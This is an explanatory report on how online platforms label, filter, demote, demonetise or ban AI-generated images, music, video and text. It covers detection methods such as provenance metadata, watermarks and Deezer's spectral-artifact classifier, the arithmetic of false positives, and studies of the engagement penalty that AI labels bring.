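# How platforms label, separate and ban AI-generated content, and what this does to public attitudes and provenance standards

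## What platforms do with AI-generated content

AI-generated content is images, audio, video or text made wholly or mainly by a generative model, a program that produces new material from a written prompt or an example. Image generators reached the general public in 2022. Their output soon appeared on art communities, stock image libraries and social networks, and the companies running them had to decide whether to treat it differently from other content. Some labelled it, while others hid it, ranked it lower, stopped paying for it or banned it.

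Consider a photorealistic picture of a woman at a market stall, generated from a one-line prompt. The woman does not exist.

Instagram requires people to label the realistic AI-generated images they post. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a rule of 2 December 2026 under which Instagram stops recommending realistic AI-generated images and videos that it finds without a label. The post stays up, and the uploader can restore its reach by adding the label or asking for a review, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The requirement is new for still images. As late as April 2026, a help page from Meta, Instagram's parent company, required labels on realistic video and audio but exempted images.

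Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustration, manga and novels, requires uploaders to mark AI-generated pictures. Under the system pixiv announced in *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work* (2022), these pictures carry a label and appear in a separate ranking, and visitors can choose to see fewer of them. Pixiv later changed its terms to forbid selling them through pixiv Requests, where fans commission work.

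Adobe Stock, which licenses pictures for commercial use, considers AI-generated pictures for sale. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* (June 2026 version) ask contributors to tick one box declaring the use of generative AI and another certifying that any person shown is fictional. Getty Images, which also licenses pictures, stopped accepting AI-generated ones in 2022 and said it would remove those it already had, according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*. PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023) reports that Getty repeated the ban a year later in an email to contributors and explicitly extended it to tools built on Firefly, Adobe's own generator.

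### From a label to a ban

Any measure that treats AI-generated content differently from other content is a form of separation. Platforms use six main ones.

A label adds a notice to a work but leaves the work in place. Either the uploader declares the AI use (self-declaration) or the platform adds the notice based on its own checks (a platform-applied label). YouTube does both. Creators must disclose realistic AI-generated material, and in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), YouTube announced that from May 2026 it would label a video itself if the creator gave no answer and its systems found significant photorealistic AI use. It said in the same announcement that the label would move to a more prominent place, directly under the player, and that a label alone does not change how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

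User filters let each viewer decide how much AI-generated work to see. pixiv shows it by default and lets people reduce how much appears. ArtStation, a portfolio site with a marketplace, lets sellers tag products as made with AI and lets buyers hide the tagged products, as described in ArtStation's *AI Filters*. Both systems depend heavily on uploaders being honest. The art community DeviantArt has a "Suppress AI" setting that uses several signals besides the artist's own label. DeviantArt acknowledges in *Four browse settings to configure your feed* that the setting misses some AI work and occasionally hides work made without AI, which is a false positive. Filters also don't help people who don't know about them, and pixiv said in 2023 that many of its users didn't know about its filter, according to Automaton's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse, imitation, data collection* (2023).

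Ranking AI-generated content lower takes the choice away from the viewer. Medium, a site for essays and articles, keeps fully AI-generated pieces out of its algorithmic promotion, according to a survey of 40 platforms in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). An honest label therefore does not help the author. Instagram's new rule reduces the reach of AI-generated pictures only when they lack a label and restores it once the label is added, which gives uploaders a reason to label their work that Medium's rule does not.

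Some platforms put AI-generated work in a separate section. The clearest case is pixiv, which ranks AI-generated pictures separately. They remain public and searchable, but they no longer take places from hand-drawn pictures in the main ranking.

Some platforms also restrict earning money from AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues found that Medium, pixiv and Reddit forbid users to make money from it. SoundCloud, a music service, approves AI-generated tracks for paid distribution only if they were made with its partner companies' tools. DeviantArt allows sales if the seller labels the work, and may refund the buyer if the seller does not. YouTube creators who persistently fail to disclose their use of AI risk suspension from the programme that pays them, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*.

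Some platforms ban AI-generated content. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, prohibits AI-generated text everywhere except in members' own profiles, and Yelp prohibits reviews that a chatbot has drafted or revised. In January 2026, the music shop Bandcamp barred music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" (Ars Technica, *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*, 2026). Several art sites had banned AI pictures as early as 2022.

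This order of severity is only rough. An illustrator who lives on commissions may lose more from a limit on earning than a hobbyist loses from a ban, and platforms combine measures, as pixiv does with four. Labelling, the mildest measure, is not always the platform's choice, because the EU, India, China and New York now require labels on some advertisements, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

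### Generated or merely assisted

All six measures must distinguish AI-generated work from AI-assisted work, which a person makes partly with a generative model. pixiv counts a work as AI-generated if AI does all or most of the production. TikTok's definition, which Gao and colleagues quote, covers anything that a machine-learning process has generated or modified. TikTok would therefore count a photograph with one AI-retouched corner as AI-generated, but pixiv would not.

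Adobe has the most concrete rule about which uses of AI require a label. Contributors must label a picture if they used AI to add a new person or animal or to recolour the main subject, but not if they used it to extend or recolour the background or remove a distracting passer-by. The test is roughly whether AI changed the subject of the picture. Bandcamp's "substantial part" test leaves much more to judgement, because musicians use AI for everything from cleaning up a recording to generating the whole song.

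### The reasons platforms give

General social networks mostly treat AI-generated content as a problem of deception. Instagram justified its December rule by claiming that people who see realistic content "want to know whether it was made with AI". However many AI cartoons there are, Instagram exempts them because nobody mistakes something like a talking strawberry for real.

AI-generated personas can be used to deceive people for money. The trade site Net Influencer cites a Wired investigation of more than two dozen apparently AI-generated male influencers promoting a dating app, and New York Times reporting on hundreds of AI-generated doctors and healers, some of them promoting supplements. Viewers who see an AI label on such an account learn that the doctor is AI-generated, but they still don't know whether the supplement works.

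Getty banned AI-generated images for legal reasons. Its 2022 statement cited open questions about the copyright of the models' output and unresolved rights in the pictures used to train them. Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* argues that this sets Getty apart from the art sites that had acted a little earlier. American law gives considerable protection to a site that only hosts user uploads, as long as it removes infringing items on request, so art sites could worry about the quantity and quality of AI images instead.

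DeviantArt reported a 1,000 per cent rise in AI art submissions over four months in 2022, according to Artnet News. In 2023, pixiv complained that individual users were uploading so much in a short time that browsing became difficult. Stack Overflow also objects to the quality of AI answers. It cites the risk of invented facts, and argues that anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could already have asked a chatbot, so a copied answer adds nothing even when it is correct.

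The final reason is that platforms want to keep the loyalty of human creators. Medium describes itself as a place for "human storytelling", and Gao and colleagues interpret the disclosure rules of DeviantArt, Medium and pixiv as attempts to distinguish human work and protect its makers' rights. This is also in the platforms' own interest, since an art site that loses its artists has little left to show.

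These are the reasons companies publish, but their actual motives may differ. Most of the companies with rules about AI-generated content also help people produce it. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 17 of the 40 platforms had their own AI tools, and 16 of those 17 were among the 27 platforms with explicit rules. Even Stack Overflow has its own AI tool. Fourteen of the 17 platforms offered tools for making creative content, and seven offered tools for businesses, such as tools for producing advertisements.

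Part of the explanation is commercial. Meta has put very large sums into AI and built its chatbot into Instagram and Facebook, as Harrison Dupré notes, so a general campaign against AI content would also target its own product. DeviantArt's management was more resigned when it launched an image generator in 2022, calling the technology "a force we can't ignore". Platforms also have a practical advantage with their own tools, because they know for certain what those tools made. Nine of the platforms in the survey automatically label such output, and YouTube does not let creators remove the label.

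### A survey of 40 platforms

Gao and colleagues conducted the broadest study of these policies, covering 40 platforms. They took 20 from an earlier study of content moderation and 20 from the thousand most visited websites in a ranking dated 22 March 2025. Two researchers visited each site to check that it was available in English and that users could create, share and discuss content. From April to June 2025, the team used an automated program to download 2,518 web pages and kept 431 relevant passages.

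Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated content. The other 13, including Bluesky, Tumblr and Goodreads, relied on their general rules. The researchers identified six approaches, and most platforms used several.

| Approach | Platforms, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Applying existing rules (on impersonation or hate speech, for example) to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Requiring, encouraging or adding labels | 18 |
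| Giving users filters, guidance or other help | 17 |
| Controlling what the platform's own AI tools produce and how users share it | 14 |
| Limiting how people earn from AI-generated content | 6 |
| Restricting its posting or promotion even when it breaks no other rule | 5 |

The most common approach is to extend existing rules to AI-generated content. For example, a platform that forbids impersonation adds that the ban covers impersonation by AI. Rarer measures appear mostly on sites for creative work and shared knowledge. The five platforms with special restrictions on AI-generated content are Medium, Pixabay, SoundCloud, Stack Overflow and Yelp. Six platforms limit earning from it, and only Reddit among them resembles a general social network.

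The two groups also apply different tests to the same work. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Vimeo tied compulsory disclosure to realism, or whether a viewer might think the content is real. DeviantArt, Medium and pixiv tie it to authorship, or how much of the work the machine did. An AI-generated painting of a dragon needs no label under the realism test because viewers know dragons aren't real, but it needs one on pixiv because visitors there care who painted it. Much of the apparent inconsistency between platforms comes from this difference in what the label is for.

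The survey records only what platforms publish, and the researchers warn that practice can differ. It covers popular English-language social media, so it excludes Getty, Adobe Stock and Bandcamp. Google funded the work, employs one of the researchers and owns YouTube, one of the platforms studied. Some findings are out of date. In mid-2025 the team found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people contest a mistaken AI label, but YouTube now lets creators correct most mistaken labels, and Instagram offers a review.

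### Signals in the file and guesses from the content

A rule about AI-generated content has little effect if the platform can only rely on what uploaders say. Thirteen platforms in the survey described their own ways of checking, which fall into two kinds.

Nine platforms look for signals left by the tool that generated the content. One such signal is provenance data, which is information attached to a file about how, when and with what tool someone made it. Content Credentials, an industry standard from a coalition called C2PA, store this data with a cryptographic signature so that software can detect later tampering with the record. Provenance data can still be separated from the file. Another signal is a watermark, which is part of the content itself, either as a visible mark or as an invisible pattern in the pixels or sound that suitable software can find. Both depend on the generator's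 maker choosing to add them, and Gao and colleagues note that determined users can get around either.

Five platforms also use classifiers, which work without anyone's cooperation. A classifier is a model trained on human-made and AI-generated work that estimates, from the content alone, the probability that a piece is AI-generated. Wherever a platform sets the threshold for action, the classifier will miss some AI-generated work and flag some human work.

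### Measuring what a policy does

Suppose an art site bans AI pictures and its artists then post less. The ban may be the cause, or artists everywhere may have been posting less that month. Difference-in-differences is a way to separate these two explanations. It subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group over the same period.

In an invented example, artists on the site with the ban go from 10 pictures a month to 6, while artists on a similar site without one go from 8 to 7. The estimated effect of the ban is (6 − 10) − (7 − 8) = −3 pictures a month. A before-and-after comparison of the first site alone would overstate the effect as −4.

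*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, by Kim, Jin and Lee, studies the arrival of AI by comparing pixiv illustrators who were more and less exposed to competition from it. Those who drew characters from franchises with larger influxes of AI pictures cut their uploads more than others did.

The subtraction gives a causal effect only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. Researchers can check whether they did in earlier months, but can't observe what would have happened afterwards. The policy must also leave the comparison group unaffected, which is hard to guarantee when people and pictures move freely. Kim and colleagues found that the more exposed illustrators branched out into a wider range of franchises, where they may have begun to compete with the less exposed ones. A ban can also push AI pictures from the site that adopts it to the comparison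 site.

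## How a platform decides that something was made with AI

Suppose someone uploads the generated picture of the woman at the market stall. A platform has four ways to decide whether it was made with AI. The uploader can declare it, the file can carry a signal from the generator, a classifier can estimate the likelihood from the picture alone, or a human reviewer can look at it and judge.

These kinds of evidence differ in strength, and Chinese rules in force since September 2025 treat them differently. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes three categories of content that platforms must label under these rules. Content is "confirmed" if its metadata identify it as AI-generated, "user-declared" if it has no such metadata but the user says it is AI-generated, and "suspected" if the platform's own detection is the only evidence.

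### Asking the uploader

YouTube asks creators at upload whether they used AI, and labels the video if they say yes. Asking takes almost no effort and can reveal AI use that leaves no trace in the file. It fails when creators lie, skip the question or misunderstand it.

An honest creator could easily misjudge which uses of AI YouTube requires them to declare. They must declare AI-generated footage of a surfer in Maui added to a travel video, but they need not declare an AI-generated backdrop that makes a car seem to move, or a clone of their own voice used for a dub.

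Platforms still depend heavily on these answers. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. Creators had applied 42 per cent of the AI labels on Instagram and 37 per cent of those on TikTok. X and YouTube don't reveal who applied a label. A quarter of the search terms were about AI, such as "madewithai", and people who use such tags are probably more willing than most to declare that they used AI, so the share may be lower among posts without such tags.

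### Signals in the file

The platform can also check the file for provenance data or a watermark. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and tested them with four free verification tools. Fifteen of the 17 carried machine-readable signals. Grok and Adobe attached Content Credentials, for example, and Gemini, OpenAI and Runway also added SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Luma added only a visible mark.

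Finding such a signal is strong evidence of AI use, because cameras and paintbrushes don't leave a generator's watermark. The absence of a signal is very weak evidence of human work, since the generator may never have added one or the file may have lost it before reaching the platform.

A missing signal is weak evidence that a person made a work. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 uploads are AI-generated, and half of those arrive with a signal the platform can read. The platform labels those 500 works, all correctly. The other 500 are among the 9,500 works without a signal, so a missing signal lowers the chance that a work is AI-generated from 10 per cent to about 5. A platform that treated a missing signal as proof of human authorship would be wrong about those 500 works.

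A signal may also not show how much AI someone used. Content Credentials can record either a small AI edit to a photograph or a picture generated entirely by AI, so software that checks only whether a record exists will treat the two the same.

### Deezer's music detector

A classifier scores the content, and the platform acts if the score passes a threshold. The French streaming service Deezer has used a classifier to scan new music since early 2025 (Deezer, 2026), and its researchers have published much of the method.

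AI music generators usually have two parts. One composes a compressed version of the song, and a decoder then expands it into a sound wave. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, looked only for traces of the decoder. They took 25,000 real songs and made nine copies of each by compressing and re-expanding it in different ways. Using the same songs for both groups matters because a classifier trained on human classical music and AI-generated pop might simply learn to recognise classical music. The best version of their classifier was 99.8 per cent accurate on songs held back from training. It also detected 99.9 per cent of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a generator with both parts.

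Deezer's researchers then explained mathematically why the traces exist in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). Many decoders contain layers that lengthen a sequence of numbers by a factor *k*. Such a layer inserts *k* − 1 zeros after each number, then smooths the result with a small learned filter. A sequence that had *f* values per second now has *kf*.

Inserting zeros makes the original spectrum repeat at every multiple of *f*. That spectrum normally has a strong peak at zero frequency, which corresponds to the signal's average value. Copies of the peak therefore appear at *f*, 2*f*, 3*f* and so on, up to half the new rate. Counting the one at zero, there are *k*/2 + 1 peaks, with *k*/2 rounded down, so a layer with a factor of 8 produces five. The smoothing filter has too few adjustable numbers to remove them all.

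Each additional layer repeats the copies made by the layers before it. Encodec, a widely used decoder, has four such layers with factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which together lengthen the sequence 320 times. At an output rate of 48,000 values per second, this produces 161 peaks, one every 150 hertz from 0 to 24,000 hertz.

The positions of the peaks don't depend on the music used to train the generator. The researchers trained another decoder, DAC, four times: once on each of two music collections, and twice on a third from different random starting points. The peaks appeared in the same places each time, with slightly different heights. If a lawsuit forced a company to retrain its generator on licensed music, the peaks would therefore stay in the same places as long as the company kept the same design.

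A simple detector built on this finding averages the spectrum over the whole track to blur out the melody, then subtracts the smooth background to leave only the peaks. It keeps the band from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz and feeds this band to a logistic regression, a basic statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. The detector has about 10,000 adjustable numbers and performed about as well on familiar generators as a model with 20 million.

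Other groups have found the same kind of trace. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) reports similar regular ripples in music from the generator JASCO, and Deezer's research inspired a browser extension described in the University of Chicago's *Is that song AI-generated?*. Afchar, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues note in *AI-Music Detection* that Deezer's working detector has several layers that the paper leaves out.

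### New generators

A detector that recognises a generator's design can fail when that design changes. The simple detector was trained on tracks from Suno v3.5 and one version of Udio, and it caught every test track from both. Among versions it was not trained on, it caught at least 99.9 per cent of the tracks from two older versions of Suno, but only 39.83 per cent of those from another version of Udio. The researchers suspect that Udio had changed its decoder between versions. The 20-million-number model caught 96 per cent of the tracks from that other Udio version, so they evidently contained other traces.

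Afchar and colleagues had seen a starker version of this in their first study. A classifier trained on one family of decoders usually caught almost nothing when tested on another. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so a score near zero means that the classifier labelled nearly every unfamiliar AI track as real. The researchers concluded that it detects known traces and defaults to "real" when it finds none. Like a missing watermark, a "no AI found" result is therefore weak evidence that a track was made without AI.

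Their remedy is regular updating, as with antivirus software. Deezer says it can add detection for almost any generator once it has examples of that generator's output. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) also reports "significant progress" on detecting music from generators for which Deezer has no specific training data, but gives no figure. Until an update arrives, music from a new generator may go unlabelled while music from Suno is labelled. Image detectors have a similar problem. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, they can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newer, unfamiliar models.

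AI-music detectors are nearly perfect on clean test tracks, but *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) treats detection on television as an unsolved problem. Background music on television often plays quietly under speech, which masks the traces that detectors look for.

### Error rates and base rates

Deezer's *How much AI music is there in your playlists?* gives two error rates. The detector may miss 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks, and it may wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 authentic ones. Both numbers are necessary because a single "accuracy" figure would combine the two kinds of mistake. They still aren't enough to calculate how often a flag is wrong, which also depends on the base rate, the share of uploads that are AI-generated.

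A platform might run 10,000 uploads through a less accurate classifier that catches 90 per cent of AI-generated work and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human work.

| Share of uploads that are AI-generated | AI works flagged | Human works flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,000 works) | 900 | 180 | 17% |
| 1% (100 works) | 90 | 198 | 69% |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but the second has so many human works that the 2 per cent wrongly flagged outnumber all the AI-generated ones. A site whose ban keeps out most AI-generated pictures moves towards the second row. As the ban becomes more effective, a larger share of the site's accusations will be false unless it also improves the classifier.

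Deezer is in a much easier position. According to Wendel, it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of everything delivered. On a day with equal numbers of AI-generated and human tracks, Deezer's detector would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones, based on its published error rates. IRCAM, a French institute that offers a rival detector, states a false positive rate of less than 1 per cent. At the full 1 per cent, its detector would wrongly flag about 900 human tracks on the same day.

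Deezer's free playlist checker applies the technology where AI-generated music is scarcer than it is among uploads. AI-generated tracks make up around half of uploads to Deezer but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In a collection where 1 per cent of tracks are AI-generated, the published rates imply that up to about 1 flag in 100 is wrong, compared with about 1 in 10,000 at upload. That is still very good because the false positive rate is low, and a platform looking for something rare should consider that rate first.

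### Asking a person to look

Human review usually comes last, for disputed or doubtful cases. A reviewer decides based on the work and whatever context the platform supplies, such as the account's history. Unlike a classifier, a reviewer can weigh that context and ask questions. Volunteer moderators on art sites do the same job with fewer tools.

People are not very good at recognising AI-generated work. Deezer commissioned a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97 per cent could not tell AI-generated songs from human ones in a blind test with three tracks. Experience only partly helps. Three of the researchers on *Drowning in AI Slop*, all experienced with AI-generated content, annotated 500 posts using detailed rules. Two people separately judged each of 450 posts. Their agreement on the main questions was between 0.59 and 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected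 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion, sometimes after searching the internet or inspecting the account.

The same researchers found no clear sign of AI in five posts that carried a platform's AI label, even after a long search. It is impossible to tell from the posts alone whether the platforms had invisible evidence in the files or applied the labels by mistake.

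Large platforms also receive too many posts for people to check them all. Rednote, a Chinese social network, claims a "huge human reviewer group" and receives more than nine million posts a day. If each post took one minute to review, checking them all would take almost 19,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewers can therefore check only the posts that other methods select, and an AI-generated post that nothing has flagged will probably never reach them.

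### Work that is partly AI-made

AI-assisted work makes all of this harder. A singer may, for example, record her own voice over AI-generated backing.

In *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) tested a yes-or-no music detector on songs that combine human and AI-generated parts. They used 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. To imitate AI generation, they passed one recording through Encodec, then mixed it with the unprocessed one. Their detector, a reproduction of Deezer's simple detector, had made no mistakes on the same songs when both parts were real or both were processed.

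With both parts at normal volume, the detector declared 55 per cent of songs with imitation AI vocals and real accompaniment fully AI-generated, compared with 99 per cent of songs with real vocals and imitation AI accompaniment. The researchers attribute the gap to percussion, which usually dominates the high frequencies that the detector examines. When they made the AI vocals much quieter (by 12 decibels), the share flagged fell from 55 to 12 per cent. When they made them louder by the same amount, it rose to 89 per cent.

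These were simulated songs without professional mastering, and the detector Deezer actually uses may behave differently. But the result suggests that services that label only "100% AI-generated" music, as Deezer does, could mislabel songs that combine human and AI parts. The singer with AI backing would probably get the label even though the voice is hers. Someone who put an AI voice over a real band might not get it, depending on the mix.

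Rigaud and colleagues used software to separate the voice from the accompaniment and tested each part, but this failed badly. With real vocals over AI accompaniment, the detector called the vocals AI-generated in 94.7 per cent of cases, apparently because the software had spread AI traces from the accompaniment into both parts. They did better by leaving the song whole and combining the detector's score for each two-second stretch with an estimate of how loud each part was in it. The hardest task was still telling real vocals over AI accompaniment from a fully AI-generated song.

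A detector's score measures the model's confidence that a track is AI-generated, not the proportion of the track that is. Afchar and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.6 as "60 per cent AI", since a fully AI-generated track with faint traces can score low. Measuring the proportion is a separate task, which *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) addresses for songs that mix human and AI-generated parts. Image detectors also have difficulty with mixed content. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, commercial detectors that scored 91 per cent on fully AI-generated images fell to 55 per cent when AI had changed only part of a real image.

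Even if a platform could measure AI use perfectly, it would still have to decide how much is too much. YouTube began labelling AI-generated music in October 2026, according to The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music*. The label covers songs "created primarily using generative AI", as YouTube put it in a statement quoted in Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026). YouTube's example is a song whose composition and vocals both come from a generative model. A human composition with an AI voice might or might not get the label. European Commission guidelines are broader and count mixed work as generated or manipulated once the AI's contribution goes beyond standard edits. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried to apply those guidelines and found the boundary for partly AI-made posts "highly subjective".

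A yes-or-no label needs a cut-off somewhere on this scale. Wherever it is set, two nearly identical songs can fall on opposite sides, and a song with AI drums can get the same label as one that nobody played. Listeners would learn more from a label that named the part, such as "AI-generated vocals", but platforms would need the kind of detection that Rigaud and colleagues have only begun to make work.

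### Who ends up with the errors

A platform can choose who suffers from a classifier's errors by moving the threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 uploads, 100 of them AI-generated, suppose the platform requires a higher score before flagging a work, so that the classifier catches 70 per cent of AI-generated works and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of human ones. Wrong flags would fall from 198 to about 20, and missed AI-generated works would rise from 10 to 30. This would help human creators who would otherwise have been falsely labelled, but harm viewers who mistake the 20 extra unlabelled works for human ones and artists who compete with those works.

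The choice should depend on what the platform does with a flag. If a flag leads to a small notice that the creator can correct, 198 mistakes may be tolerable, but they are not if it leads to a ban or lost income.

An average error rate also doesn't show whose work gets wrongly flagged. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 per cent of human work overall might flag 20 per cent of the work of a group that makes up 5 per cent of uploaders, and only about 1 per cent of everyone else's. On Rednote and Weibo, people who write their own posts to popular templates complain of being flagged as AI. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports a similar complaint from people who make videos without showing their faces, after YouTube closed 16 channels in a campaign against low-quality AI videos. Their complaints are what one would expect if a check relied on features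 that AI-generated videos share with a particular style of human work, but they don't establish an error rate.

Appeals also change which errors remain. YouTube announced its internal detection system on 27 May 2026, according to MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026). The company has not published what the system looks for or how often it is wrong. It notifies creators when it adds a label automatically, and those who disagree can usually remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use.

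Creators can't remove the AI label from a video made with YouTube's own AI tools, a video with C2PA metadata, or one that YouTube labelled after manual review. The first two restrictions make sense, since a record from the generator is much better evidence than a classifier's estimate. But YouTube's announcement applied the second to metadata showing that a video was "fully generative AI", whereas its help page refers to any C2PA metadata. Under the help page's wording, a creator could be unable to correct a label on a lightly edited video, even though the announcement would have allowed it. The restriction for manual review is harder to defend, given how often experienced people disagree.

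Letting creators overrule the classifier helps people it has wrongly flagged, provided they notice and respond. It also means YouTube again relies on the uploader's word in disputed cases. A stricter platform could demand proof, but that would burden honest artists, some of whom have no record of how they made a picture. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand et al., 2026) argues that people can contest a false positive when they can inspect the detector's reasoning. With Deezer's published method, a reviewer could at least check the spectrum for the peaks, whereas a musician given only a score by a closed system has nothing specific to dispute.

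Some evidence suggests that YouTube's system has had an effect. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of YouTube posts with an AI label rose sharply among those uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, just after the launch. They suggest the new system as a possible cause, but the share would also rise if people uploaded more AI-generated content or creators declared it more often. Nobody knows how many of the labels are correct, so the rise could include more mistakes as well as more detections.

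## How AI labels change likes, shares and the value people give a work

Posts often get fewer likes and shares when they carry an AI label, and people value a picture less when they believe AI made it. This loss of engagement, sales or esteem from disclosing AI use is called the disclosure penalty. Its size varies widely between studies, and some find no penalty.

Much of the evidence from ordinary posts comes from TikTok. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses to posts before and after TikTok made creators disclose AI-generated content. The data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to a newsletter summary of the research, Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. The summary reports that disclosed posts received 7 to 8 per cent fewer likes, and 7 per cent less engagement when comments and shares are combined.

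Carney and the same co-authors published the final version in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026. It also reports eight preregistered experiments, for which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data, and these found lower engagement too. The researchers' explanation is that viewers think a creator who used AI made less effort, so they feel a weaker parasocial connection (a one-sided bond with someone who doesn't know them) and engage less. According to Science Says, people rated the creators' effort 15.6 per cent lower and felt 14.5 per cent less connected to them.

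Carney and colleagues ruled out three other explanations: that people thought the content was worse, were wary of artificial content, or disliked AI in general. In an earlier draft, *Made with AI* (2025), they also ruled out fear of manipulation as an explanation. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed complex and laborious to use, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters. General dislike of AI can't easily explain that, because Neural Filters are AI too.

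The evidence that perceived effort affects engagement is stronger than the evidence that feelings of connection do. Researchers can vary how much effort a disclosure implies and measure whether engagement changes, but they can't randomly assign feelings of connection. People who saw a disclosure felt less connected and engaged less. The weaker connection may have reduced their engagement, but something else about the disclosure could have caused both.

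The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes earlier experiments in which people liked a work more, and thought it better, when they believed the artist had spent longer on it. The usual explanation is that quality is hard to judge, so people use effort as a rough guide to it. Carney and colleagues found something slightly different on social media, where the penalty did not depend on people thinking the content was worse.

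### How much AI, and in what kind of post

In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) tested whether the penalty depends on the amount of AI and the type of post. In two online experiments at Copenhagen Business School, 325 and 371 people looked at Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. The content was identical under each label, so only the label could explain differences in their responses.

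In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the business school, Sørensen reports that emotional engagement was lower for AI-labelled posts than for posts labelled human-created. Some posts were emotional, like a travel influencer's sunset, and others were rational, like an explanation of a product feature.

| Type of post | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
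| Emotional | about 24 percentage points lower | about 46 percentage points lower |
| Rational | about 13 percentage points lower | about 27 percentage points lower |

The loss was about twice as large for fully generated posts as for AI-enhanced ones, and nearly twice as large for emotional posts as for rational ones. An influencer who used AI to touch up a real sunset would therefore lose almost as much as a company that generated a whole product post. Wessel's explanation is that people use social media to connect with other people, so they mind most when a machine seems to have produced the emotion. This fits the idea of a weakened bond, but the experiments did not test it directly.

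The second experiment, which used only emotional posts, also varied when people saw the label. Showing it after the post instead of before reduced the penalty for AI-enhanced content by about 13 percentage points. The timing made no difference for AI-generated content, perhaps because people felt deceived when they found out. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, similarly found that labels harmed advertisements more when shown beforehand. Labels also drew people's eyes away from the persuasive parts, and wording that implied more automation did more harm.

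These falls aren't directly comparable with the much smaller ones of 7 or 8 per cent on TikTok. The Copenhagen figures measure how people felt, and someone can feel much less moved by a post and still like it. The comparison posts also carried a "human-created" label, which almost no real post has. Part of the gap may therefore come from the human label raising people's responses rather than the AI label lowering them.

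People are also much more likely to notice a label in an experiment than on a platform. Wessel told Sørensen that many platforms make their labels easy to overlook, and cited Meta figures showing that only about 0.006 per cent of users engaged with AI labels. More users must have seen a label without tapping it. But a label that most people scroll past can't have much effect, so a platform that makes its labels more prominent, as YouTube did in 2026, may also increase the penalty.

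### Studies that find no penalty

At least one experiment found that disclosure made people more willing to engage. According to Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*, Hao Chen, Pingping Wang and Shuaikang Hao showed 479 people on a Chinese survey platform a screenshot of a TikTok video introducing a product. The half who saw a headline saying that the content was AI-generated were more willing to engage with the video but thought its quality was lower. But people who considered AI highly capable rated the quality higher when they saw the headline.

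Lau suggests that AI was a novelty that made people curious. The choice of video probably mattered too, because people watching a product introduction may have no bond with a creator to lose. The participants also looked at a still image they were asked to evaluate and only said what they intended to do, which is quite different from deciding whether to like a video while scrolling.

Studies of advertising also disagree. TV Technology's *Study* reports an experiment in which 900 Americans saw video advertisements with four kinds of AI label, none of which reduced any measure of performance. But MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which disclosing the use of AI cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, because people thought the advertisements were low-effort and assumed the products were poor. The drop was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advertisement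 promoted the efficiency of machines.

The quality of the advertisements could explain why these two results differ. The conclusion of the 900-person experiment applies only to well-made advertisements, and viewers have less reason to suspect that nobody put effort into an obviously polished video. The survey may also have missed a small effect that actual clicks would have revealed. MediaCat's explanation conflicts with part of Carney and colleagues' account, since quality mattered for the advertisements but not for the social media posts. People have more reason to worry about quality when deciding whether to buy a product than when deciding whether to like a dance video.

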